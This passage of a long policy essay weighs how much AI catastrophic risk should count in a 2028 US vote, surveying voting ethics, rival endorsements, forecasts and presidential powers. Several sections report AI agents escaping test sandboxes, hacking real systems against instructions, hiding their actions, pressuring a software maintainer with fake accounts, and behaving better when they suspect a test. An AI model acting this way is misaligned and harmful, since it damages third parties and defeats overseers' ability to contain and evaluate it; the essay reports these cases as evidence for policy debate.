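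Brennan himself thinks people are free not to vote, but must not vote badly if they do. In a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Ethics of Voting*, he writes that bad voters "pollute democracy with their votes". He does not base this duty on the consequences of a single bad vote, which almost never changes the result. He imagines a firing squad of 100 people about to shoot an innocent child, who will die whatever anyone else does. Most people think it would still be wrong to join in as the 101st. He argues that ignorant or malicious voting is wrong for the same reason, because the voter takes part in a harm they could easily stay out of.

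His critics expect more of citizens. Eric Beerbohm holds that citizens share authorship of the law even if they abstain, so they have a duty to vote for candidates who will reduce injustice. Julia Maskivker thinks people should help others when it takes very little sacrifice, and that voting meets this condition for well-informed citizens. Christopher Freiman doubts that voting is a good way to help. He recommends donating to the Against Malaria Foundation instead, because few voters know enough to pick the better candidate and one vote has so little effect.

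Beerbohm's view gives the most direct support to judging the whole platform. If voters share responsibility for what their government does, someone who chooses B because of AI shares responsibility for what B does to the uninsured, and someone who chooses A for the health plan shares responsibility for leaving AI companies to test themselves. This rules out ignoring an issue, but it doesn't determine how much each issue should count. The small chance that one vote decides the election doesn't determine that either, because it shrinks the stakes on AI and on health care by the same factor.

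People who put AI first reply that the neighbor's present needs include not being killed. By the figures that Shulman and Thornley use, an American's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe is about 0.6% per decade, and the neighbor's children face it too. Exposing people to a risk of death wrongs them today, even if the catastrophe never comes. But the neighbor still has to weigh a certain loss against a small, disputed chance of death, and people who care equally about the neighbor can disagree about which is worse.

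Brennan's requirement that voters be informed is hard to meet whether they vote on AI risk or judge the whole platform. Voters focused on AI risk need to know which candidate is safer on AI, while those judging the platform need to know about tariffs, drug prices, aid and many other issues. The research Brennan cites finds that most voters are badly informed about politics. Becoming competent on one issue is easier than on a dozen, but learning about AI does nothing to prevent the harm a candidate might do in other areas.

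### Same method, opposite candidates

People who consider every issue can still disagree about the choice: one of the two 2024 essays supported Harris and the other Trump. Both covered a range of issues and raised the possibility that the winner would be in office when AGI arrived. They appeared on the same effective altruism forum and addressed much the same readers, though the pro-Trump author had philosophical disagreements with the movement.

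| Issue | The case for Harris | The case for Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy and character | Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election should disqualify him | Character counts only through its effect on results |
| Health | Harris would spend billions more on global health and keep the White House pandemic office | Biden's price controls mean 135 fewer new drugs through 2039, and Harris would go further |
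| Economy | Trump's tariffs would hurt growth and relations with allies | Trump's tax cuts would raise investment, while Harris's rent caps would hold back housing |
| Climate | Trump would add 4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2030 | No discussion |
| Farm animals | Harris defended California's animal welfare laws in court | No discussion |
| Birth rates | No discussion | JD Vance, as vice president, would try to raise them |
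| AI | Harris would respond better to new evidence and work better with other countries | Republicans could act on a danger that is still theoretical, and the US must reach AGI before China |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of issues. The first essay left out the medicines that would never be developed because of price controls. A reader of the second complained that it omitted factory farming and barely covered global health beyond drug development, even though Trump had reduced funding for PEPFAR, the HIV program that George W. Bush started. Within months, the election result had made one of its largest measurable differences in foreign aid.

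The writers also disagreed about how to weigh a candidate's conduct. Before comparing any policies, the group backing Harris ruled out any candidate who had tried to overturn an election. The writer who argued for Trump told readers to set aside blame and personal character except where they affected outcomes, and to ignore anything the next president couldn't change. He expected the election to make little difference to abortion because Roe v. Wade "cannot be overturned twice".

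The two sides drew opposite conclusions about AI from similar facts. The case for Trump rested partly on a theory about the parties. Its author argued that Democrats are a coalition of interest groups, which would focus AI policy on bias and discrimination or resist the reforms that AGI would require. Republicans, he argued, follow ideas, so they could respond to a danger that had not yet hurt anyone, as the economists behind Operation Warp Speed had done. The author had served on the AI policy committee of Project 2025, a conservative plan for Trump's second term, and reported that it took the risks of AGI seriously. The group backing Harris put more weight on the safety institute and the company commitments that the Biden administration had already secured.

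A supporter of putting AI risk first could fairly object that a long list of issues makes it easier for voters to pick a candidate out of existing loyalty and then find issues that justify the choice. But narrowing the list to AI would not have brought these writers to agree, because each thought their own candidate was safer on AI too.

Somin explained more explicitly how he combined the issues. He began with a strong presumption against Trump for trying to overturn the 2020 result, because rewarding that conduct would encourage future presidents to repeat it. He wrote that only "truly overwhelming advantages elsewhere" could outweigh it. The philosopher Michael Huemer, whom he cites, went further, thinking the danger made normal policy issues irrelevant. Somin then compared policies by their effect on freedom and human happiness, giving more weight to those a president could carry out alone.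 Trump could raise tariffs and cut legal immigration without Congress, while Harris's price controls and rent control, which Somin also considered awful, needed laws that a divided Congress was unlikely to pass. He granted that Trump might appoint better judges and be less bad on some regulations, but thought these advantages too small to matter.

Somin's way of discounting promises works for any issue, and a conservative who fears a Democrat's executive orders could use it just as well. But he never mentions AI in his essay. By his own test there was a case for including it, because Biden had created the federal reporting rules for powerful AI models by executive order, and Trump could repeal them by signing one of his own.

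## The case for giving AI risk little weight, or for preferring faster development

Somin gave no reason for leaving AI out of his comparison. People who discount AI risk on purpose have several reasons, which lead to different votes. Someone who doubts a catastrophe is likely would tell the voter in Pennsylvania to choose A for the health plan and give little thought to B's testing rule. A critic who cares most about the harm AI already does would ask what A and B plan to do about jobs and surveillance, and might find that neither offers much. Others think slowing down is the greater danger, because China would take the lead or people would lose the growth and medical progress that AI could bring. They would recommend A for leaving the companies alone.

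### Doubting the catastrophe

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made an influential case against planning for superintelligence in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects. They use "normal" to mean that governments should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, without expecting it to suddenly advance beyond human control.

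A more capable model changes the world only as people put it to use. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages. Researchers improve a model, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organizations and laws adapt. Each stage takes time, and a better model does little to shorten the later ones. Air traffic controllers still work with mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernizing are plain. Narayanan and Kapoor think the benefits and harms of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, so employers, regulators and the public get many chances to prevent the harms.

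Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about safety. Many researchers think people can only be safe from a very capable AI system if it is aligned, meaning that its goals match those of its designers. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control a system without alignment, and that doing so "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They think the most important limits lie outside the system. If a bank requires a person to approve every large transfer, for example, an AI system does not get around the rule by becoming more intelligent.

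A voter who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor would look for a candidate who makes society harder to hurt. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarizes their proposals, which include protecting democratic institutions, building the skills needed for good defenses, and taking steps that help however AI develops. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, or attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They call it brittle in their May 2026 update, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), because everything depends on a single chokepoint. Their alternative requires the government to get better at ordinary policymaking, so this voter would care more about a candidate's general competence than about a plan for superintelligence.

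They have since given AI policy more weight than the original essay might suggest. In September 2025 they wrote that their reasoning would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves. By July 2026, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, said the reasoning held "unless and until" there was a break with the past, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. He doubts that this is close. In another 2026 note, he points out that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they ship software only moderately faster and it is unclear whether users are better off. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is also skeptical of rapid self-improvement. But Narayanan also thinks people can lose control if they drop out of the process entirely, and he considers fully automated AI development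 a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. Even a voter who doubts that rapid self-improvement is close could reasonably ask candidates what they would do about fully automated AI development.

The argument is weakest where it infers that slow effects will be safe. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Some harmful uses also avoid the delays of ordinary adoption. A hacker can use a new tool the day it comes out, even though a hospital may take years to adopt a new system.

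Harm can come before deployment. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. The agents had been told explicitly not to use the web, and they tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic and Meta then admitted that their own models had also escaped containment during testing. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer, perhaps correctly, that better security would have stopped the agents, but these companies know as much about controlling AI as anyone, and they still failed to contain their models.

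Doubt would also have to be very strong to justify ignoring AI risk when voting. Suppose a voter is 90% sure that Narayanan and Kapoor are right and the election won't affect the danger, but otherwise accepts the Harris supporters' guess that the better candidate would lower the risk by 1.25 percentage points. The expected reduction is still 0.125 points, or 10 million lives. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that if AI is a normal technology, drastic restrictions do harm by concentrating control of something others need for their own defense. That harm should be counted too, but it would be much larger for a ban on superintelligence than for B's testing rule.

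### Fearing the companies instead

The journalist Brian Merchant, who wrote a sympathetic history of the Luddites, rejects the idea of extinction because he thinks AI will not go rogue. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies' own staff believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, Merchant (2026) told worried readers to fear the people and corporations behind AI instead. He wrote that the corporations' systems had hacked other companies, produced kill lists for the government and replaced workers because people had "programmed, calibrated, and directed" them to.

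That is hard to reconcile with Jacobin's account of the Hugging Face hack, in which the agents disobeyed their instructions. Merchant can still blame OpenAI for letting the hack happen, but people who worry about losing control of AI expect such a loss to involve a similarly careless company and a system that does something nobody asked for. His argument also doesn't address other kinds of AI risk. McGuire notes that current models can guide someone with no training in biology through engineering a dangerous virus, which requires a malicious person but no rogue AI. Merchant himself worries about wealthy companies gaining power through AI, which could, in an extreme case, become a seizure of power.

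Merchant suggests that the fear of extinction, though mistaken, may help fuel a movement against the technology companies. A voter who shares his views could therefore support the same candidate as someone who puts AI risk first, provided the candidate would restrain the companies. Twelve days later, in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, Merchant (2026) emphasized that Anthropic and OpenAI stood to profit from the same fear. His readers would have reason to distrust a candidate who proposed safety rules that only the largest companies could afford to follow.

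### Judging AI policy by present harms

Many critics on the left argue that AI already hurts people and that, because public attention is limited, talk of a future catastrophe draws it away from those harms. They spend little time on whether extinction is possible. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found the timing of the executives' September warnings suspicious, because people across the political spectrum were turning against data centers and AI in classrooms. She added that the people who profit from AI would probably also profit from investment in AI safety.

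Some critics go further and say the industry invented or exaggerated the danger. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls extinction a story imposed by the industry. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, Maréchal (2026) complains that beliefs from the fringes of the technology industry now pass for settled fact, including the belief that society can only adapt to AI. Others use the scholar Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies selling it. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna dismiss AI as elaborate autocomplete. Even if they are right that AI understands nothing, the agents that hacked Hugging Face still caused damage.

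A voter who shares this view would ask whether a candidate would protect workers when employers bring in AI, and whether the government could use AI to watch people. McGuire explains that federal agencies can buy Americans' location, spending and browsing records from data brokers without a warrant. There used to be too much data to analyze, but AI makes the analysis easy. B's testing rule would do nothing about these purchases. A candidate who would ban them could win this voter over on AI policy without having any view on AI risk.

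This position combines easily with Narayanan and Kapoor's. A reviewer for Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, points out that their argument does not extend to laws against harms that AI causes now, such as deepfakes and lost jobs. A voter can think a catastrophe unlikely and still want strict rules on AI.

Leigh Phillips, who wrote the Jacobin essay, answers these critics from the left. Phillips grants that Silicon Valley has oversold other products, including cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and that predictions of doom, from overpopulation to the Y2K bug, proved wrong. But in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the wolf was real, and the false alarms left people unprepared. The companies' motives are also weak evidence of whether the danger exists. Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that seems unlikely to benefit OpenAI, since it would permanently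 ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI research until the government had a strict safety regime.

The 2026 midterms were evidence against the claim that worry about catastrophe crowds out other concerns. Data centers dominated the ads about AI, despite heavy news coverage of the executives' warnings. One campaign cannot settle the question, but at least one prominent politician, Sanders, has campaigned on both catastrophic risk and a moratorium on data centers.

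### Treating delay as the danger

JD Vance argued for faster AI development in his first major speech abroad as vice president, at an AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. According to GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025), he said he was there "to talk about AI opportunity", not AI safety. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes his warnings that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future and that too much regulation might "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". In extracts reprinted in Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*, he also said AI would never replace human beings and would make people "more productive, more prosperous, and more free". R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a defense of permissionless innovation, the principle that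 people should be free to build new technology without first getting government permission.

Vance suggested even then that companies asking for regulation might want to crush their future competitors. He returned to the idea on 14 September 2026, two days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) reports that he felt "a little bit weird" about companies begging for regulation and thought it seemed like "a bit of a Trojan horse". He did not name any companies or say what they hoped to gain. He acknowledged that AI had risks but did not endorse a pause. He said the administration wanted to "regulate smartly" while staying ahead of China, and he wanted Congress and the White House to agree on the rules.

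His suspicion is reasonable, and people with very different politics share it. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the possibility that the companies want to cement their position and block new rivals. The companies have also changed their message. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman dismissed the need for further AI regulation in Europe at the time of the Paris summit. The change could mean that the danger has become clearer to him or that regulation has become more useful to OpenAI. Either way, a voter can check which companies a proposed rule would burden. A rule that applied only to the largest developers would burden the companies asking for it and spare the start-ups.

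The argument about China holds only if the country that leads in AI gains an advantage that others could not easily reverse, American restraint puts that lead at risk, China is unwilling to slow down too, and Chinese leadership would be worse than the extra danger of moving fast. Swanson (2026), in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, argues that two powerful new Chinese models should jolt Americans out of their fear of AI. Swanson, of the conservative Heritage Foundation, thinks the ultimate threat is a partnership between the government and the big AI companies in the name of safety. A voter persuaded by him would look for a candidate who resists new AI laws and relies on competition between many companies.

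But the race with China is not enough to decide between A and B. McGuire says every other national security priority depends on keeping the American lead, but he still wants the government to test AI models before deployment, as it does with medicines. He opposes a drastic pause, but he thinks one policy can cover safety, the sharing of economic gains and a bigger lead over China. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) also treats managing risks as a core part of competing. A few weeks of testing would erase the American lead only if China were just a few weeks behind. If nobody can control a superintelligence, building one first does not protect a country.

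The argument from growth and medicine does not depend on competition with a rival. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent 5% of those deaths, a figure invented for illustration, delaying it by a year would mean 3 million more deaths. On these numbers, a delay that lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.04 percentage points would still save more lives than it lost, on average, even counting only people alive today. A voter who thinks the delay would achieve less than that has a good reason to prefer speed, as long as the benefits reach people. Vance himself has worried that they might not, telling the podcaster Joe Rogan that if all the wealth from AI went to one segment of people, the result would be communism. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) reply in *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* that broader private ownership would spread the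 gains.

People who favor speed do not always think AI matters less than other issues. 凤凰网's *万斯谈美国AI新动向* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on The Washington Post, says that President Trump rejected the executives' call to slow down and blamed negative forces for hyping things that would never happen. Nine days later he told the United Nations, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Someone who takes that literally can adopt all five premises of the case for putting AI risk first. They could argue that defeat by China would be an enormous and perhaps permanent harm, that the next president may be in office when the race is decided, that this president's rules could win or lose it, and that the candidates would set different rules.

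*AI is not normal technology* reaches a similar conclusion from the belief that AI is extraordinarily powerful. The post argues that the United States therefore must not slow its defenses while its adversaries speed up their attacks, and that the West must keep control of the technology. A Pennsylvania voter who accepted this could vote for A despite preferring B's plans on other issues, because of the same testing rule that leads a neighbor who prefers A's health plan to vote for B. Their votes would cancel out, even though both would tell a pollster that AI was their most important issue.

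## Whether the danger falls within the next president's term

Both Pennsylvania neighbors assume that the president elected in 2028 will be in office when the big decisions about AI come up. That term runs from January 2029 to January 2033. Forecasts from 2026 put the arrival of extremely capable AI anywhere from 2027 to the middle of the century, partly because the forecasters disagree and partly because they are dating different milestones.

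### What the forecasts date

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which they define as roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. On 10 November they wrote that they all think this will likely happen in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, when the presidential primaries begin.

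Their main evidence is an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI's contribution to research explained perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In August, the AI Futures Project had estimated a less than 4% chance, even under its most aggressive model, that AI would speed up progress this much by November.

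Lifland and colleagues then projected the trend forward. Extending a straight line through measurements of AI's "research taste", its judgment about which research to pursue, gives July or September 2027 for the milestone. Using Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI can automate gives late 2027, and using workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods draw heavily on recent data from one company, and Anthropic redacted part of METR's report. The forecasters also published in a hurry and warned that their modeling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn their main conclusions.

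Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts think even superintelligent AI could arrive as early as 2027, while Trump is still president.

A much larger panel gave much later dates. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, between 20 April and 11 May. It asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

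- It outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047. Multiplying the experts' two probabilities gives about a 20% chance by 2039, so the chance by January 2033 must be lower.

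Panelists answering this question predict what other panelists will say, which is not quite the same as predicting AGI. According to readers' comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, the Forecasting Research Institute had to correct an error involving a similar question.

The early and late forecasts conflict because Lifland and colleagues expect automated research to quickly produce AI that outperforms nearly every lawyer, accountant and engineer. Without that expectation, both forecasts could be right, since a company could automate its own research in 2027 and still take decades to sell such a system at an affordable price. The disagreement is partly about how far AI can speed up AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, describes experts disagreeing about this at a workshop in July 2025. METR has since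 found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration at Anthropic, but limits on computing power could still constrain further gains.

### Whose dates to trust

The institute's panel answered six months before METR's report, and AI was already advancing faster than the panel expected. When the survey opened, the best model had an 80% chance of completing a software task that takes a human expert 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that this task length would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR measured Anthropic's Mythos at 3.1 hours.

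In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found the same pattern when he compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The institute's paper on its method, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), cites evidence that superforecasters stay accurate over several years of geopolitical forecasting. That skill may not carry over to predicting AI progress.

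The AI Futures Project has erred in the other direction, by expecting progress too soon. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on their scenario's measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as the scenario described, a figure they later revised to 75%. At the 65% pace, the advance from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, around the time the next president takes office.

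The group's dates also move a lot. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows its forecasters expecting AGI later and later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the dates had barely changed, less than three months before their biggest change. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but a voter should expect these dates to move again before November 2028.

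Other forecasts fall between the extremes. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, which predates METR's report, puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from about 15%. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away, according to the AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). AGI would then arrive between October 2028 and October 2029, a range that includes the inauguration.

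### Before, during or after the term

If the AI Futures Project is right that the danger will come before 2029, the president who matters most is Trump, together with the Congress elected in November 2026. AI pioneers warn that governments may lose their chance to act once AI begins improving itself (Olson 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*). A vote in 2028 would come too late to influence the first decisions. Someone who accepts this forecast should put most of their effort into officials already in office, as Linch (2026) recommends in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*. He asks Americans to call their representatives and urges policymakers to consider pausing or slowing frontier development. Seth Herd's plan to spend the time through 2027 finding and persuading presidential candidates would be less useful.

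The 2028 election could still matter a great deal. The 2027 forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, though Lifland and colleagues want one. If the government imposed a pause in 2027, the next president would decide whether to keep it. If nobody slowed down and people kept control of the AI, the next president would command the armed forces of a country with superhuman AI. A voter worried about a seizure of power would then have even more reason to care about a candidate's respect for law. The choice of president would affect AI risk unless a catastrophe had already happened or AI was already beyond anyone's control.

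**Between 2029 and 2033.** People who put AI risk first usually have this case in mind, and it doesn't require research to keep accelerating. Linch argues that superhuman AI could arrive as early as 2028 or 2029 even if the recent doubling in pace was a one-time jump. New presidents often need months to get senior officials confirmed, so if the decisive systems appeared in 2029, a candidate who already had advisers and a plan would have a large advantage over one who meant to study the problem. If the systems appeared in 2032, the candidate's ability to learn would matter more than the plan.

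**Well after 2033.** The institute's median forecasts put four or more presidential elections between 2028 and AGI, so the next president would mainly prepare for it. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarizes a strategy for this kind of uncertainty from RAND, a policy research organization, which wants the United States to spend money now to keep its options open. Among other things, the government would learn to track who has large amounts of computing power, develop technology for verifying international agreements, train expert regulators and write emergency plans.

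If the danger comes after the next president's term, voters have less reason to give up A's health plan, because they can choose a more cautious president later. But safeguards take time to build, and a successor can remove them quickly, as Trump did with Biden's reporting rules. A president who did nothing for four years would also leave the next one less prepared.

Voters can assign some probability to each case. A voter might think the decisive period will probably come before 2029 or after 2033 and still see a one-in-four chance that it falls within the term. That chance is enough to support the timing premise, which requires only that the next president *may* be in office during that period, but it doesn't justify treating the 2028 election as the last chance to influence AI.

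### How probable a catastrophe is

None of these forecasts gives the date of a catastrophe. AI could pass every milestone without killing anyone, and someone could use a much weaker model to make a pathogen long before AGI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey measures how large and how beneficial experts expect AI's effects to be, but its published highlights include no probability of catastrophe. About 58% of the experts and 70% of the superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 42% of the public. On average, the experts gave an 11% chance that by 2040 AI would be as consequential as the rise of humans, the top level of the survey's scale. Someone can expect AI to turn out well and still think it has a 5% chance of killing everyone, so these answers are compatible with serious worry.

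Voters have to rely on older surveys for actual probabilities. The one that Jones cites, with medians of 5% and 10%, dates from 2023. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the same institute, the median expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to close that gap. The superforecasters have predicted the speed of AI poorly, which is a reason to trust their low number less, but their estimate of the danger could still be right.

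The newest warnings come from individuals. *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026) reports that people in the industry think AI could exterminate humanity within the decade. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a similar warning, and *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that other AI researchers backed him while the Pentagon rejected the warning. Mowshowitz thinks everyone will likely die if AI research automates itself as fast as the trend suggests, though he allows that it might go well. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, takes the risks seriously but calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed a November statement about the risks Anthropic is taking. People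 who feel strongly are the most likely to speak up or sign, so none of this shows what a typical expert believes.

How much of the danger falls within one presidential term depends heavily on timing. If Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% risk over a century were spread evenly, any four years would carry about 0.4 percentage points. The guesses by the group that backed Harris in 2024 put the chance of a catastrophe from AGI built before 2032 at about 8%. That is about 20 times as high, though neither number is extreme in this debate. The harm might also come after the president who allowed it has left office. If a company built an uncontrollable system in 2031 and it caused a disaster in 2036, the 2028 winner's decisions would still have mattered.

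### The 2026 break-ins as evidence

Several AI models broke into real computer systems during tests in 2026. The best-known case is the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four others. The testers had told the Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything in the four cases, but it concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

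The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in July. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute says that no harm resulted. When its researchers replayed the scenario, the model was no less likely to attack if told that the target was a real, unrelated person, so confusion about whether the target was real can't fully explain what it did.

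These incidents are good evidence that current models can attack real systems without anyone intending it, and that leading companies and a specialist government agency can fail to contain them. But we can't estimate the probability of extinction from them. The models were working on hacking tasks people had given them, in at least one case with the usual safeguards switched off, and the damage was limited. To cause a catastrophe, AI systems would have to do far more harm, over a longer period, against people trying to stop them.

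In a passage quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic warns that as AI systems design their successors, today's occasional failures could become more common and harder to explain, until people can no longer control the systems. If so, the danger would rise sharply once AI took over AI research, which the AI Futures Project expects in 2027. This is a prediction, though, and the UK institute's results could support or undercut it. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario, which may mean that training is making them safer. But they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so they may have behaved better only because they suspected a test.

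## What a president can change about AI risk

The choice of president affects AI risk only if the winner can do something about it. Seth Herd argues in *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* that a president has many ways to control AI companies without new laws, and that presidents have usually acted first in emergencies because Congress and the courts are slower. He is right that presidents can act quickly. Donald Trump repealed the main federal rule on frontier AI on his first day back in office, and less than 17 months later his administration took two of the world's most capable models offline with a single letter. But courts can block what a president does alone, and the next president can undo it.

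### Executive orders and the change of 2025

In an executive order, the president tells federal agencies how to use powers they already have. The order takes effect as soon as the president signs it, but it can't authorize spending that Congress hasn't approved, and a later president can revoke it.

Part of President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than any known model had used at the time, had to report the training run, its protections against theft and the results of its safety tests. Companies did not need permission to train or release models. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent version of the reporting rule in September 2024 but did not finish it before Biden left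 office.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later, in order 14179, he told officials to review everything agencies had done under it and to suspend or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI. Some of Biden's safeguards survived the review:

| Safeguard under Biden | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Companies had to report on their most powerful models | Ended in January 2025 |
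| The AI Safety Institute tested models by agreement with companies | Survived. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and focused it on national security |
| Federal agencies had to follow rules on their own use of AI | Replaced in April 2025 by lighter rules, which still require checks on high-impact uses |
| Federally funded researchers had to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences | Trump told officials in May 2025 to revise or replace the standard |

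Trump's AI plan of July 2025 also mixed deregulation with safety work. According to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, the plan removes regulations and ties some federal funding to how states treat AI, while prioritizing testing models, understanding how they work inside, and preventing biological attacks.

A president can't repeal state laws by order, so in December 2025 Trump had the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The department has since joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, as AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* records. Congress had already refused a similar request in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year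 ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

On 2 June 2026, after AI models had become much better at hacking, Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. According to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), the access could last up to 30 days, and classified tests would determine which models qualify. Another law firm, Lewis Brisbois, calls the order a "notable departure" for an administration that had resisted anything that might slow innovation. In one respect it went further than Biden's order, which made companies report their own test results but did not ask them to hand models over. But Trump's order was voluntary, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) wondered whether officials would use the reviews to extract concessions from developers.

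### The letter that took two models offline

Ten days later, the administration showed how much pressure it could apply. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He demanded that the company cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* calls the demand a 90-minute ultimatum. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer.

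The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains that officials were worried about a way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for hacking. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written reasons. The administration had lifted the restrictions by 1 July. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. After that, any company deciding whether to join the voluntary reviews had to consider what might happen if it refused.

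This is the best evidence for Herd's view that a president can act without Congress. But the government used export controls, which exist to keep technology away from foreigners and do not clearly allow a president to stop an American company from training a model at home and letting only its American staff use it. Anthropic complied, so no court decided whether the letter was lawful. The letter also cut off customers' access to models Anthropic had already built, which does little to prevent a company from losing control of a model during training.

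### Chips, contracts and emergencies

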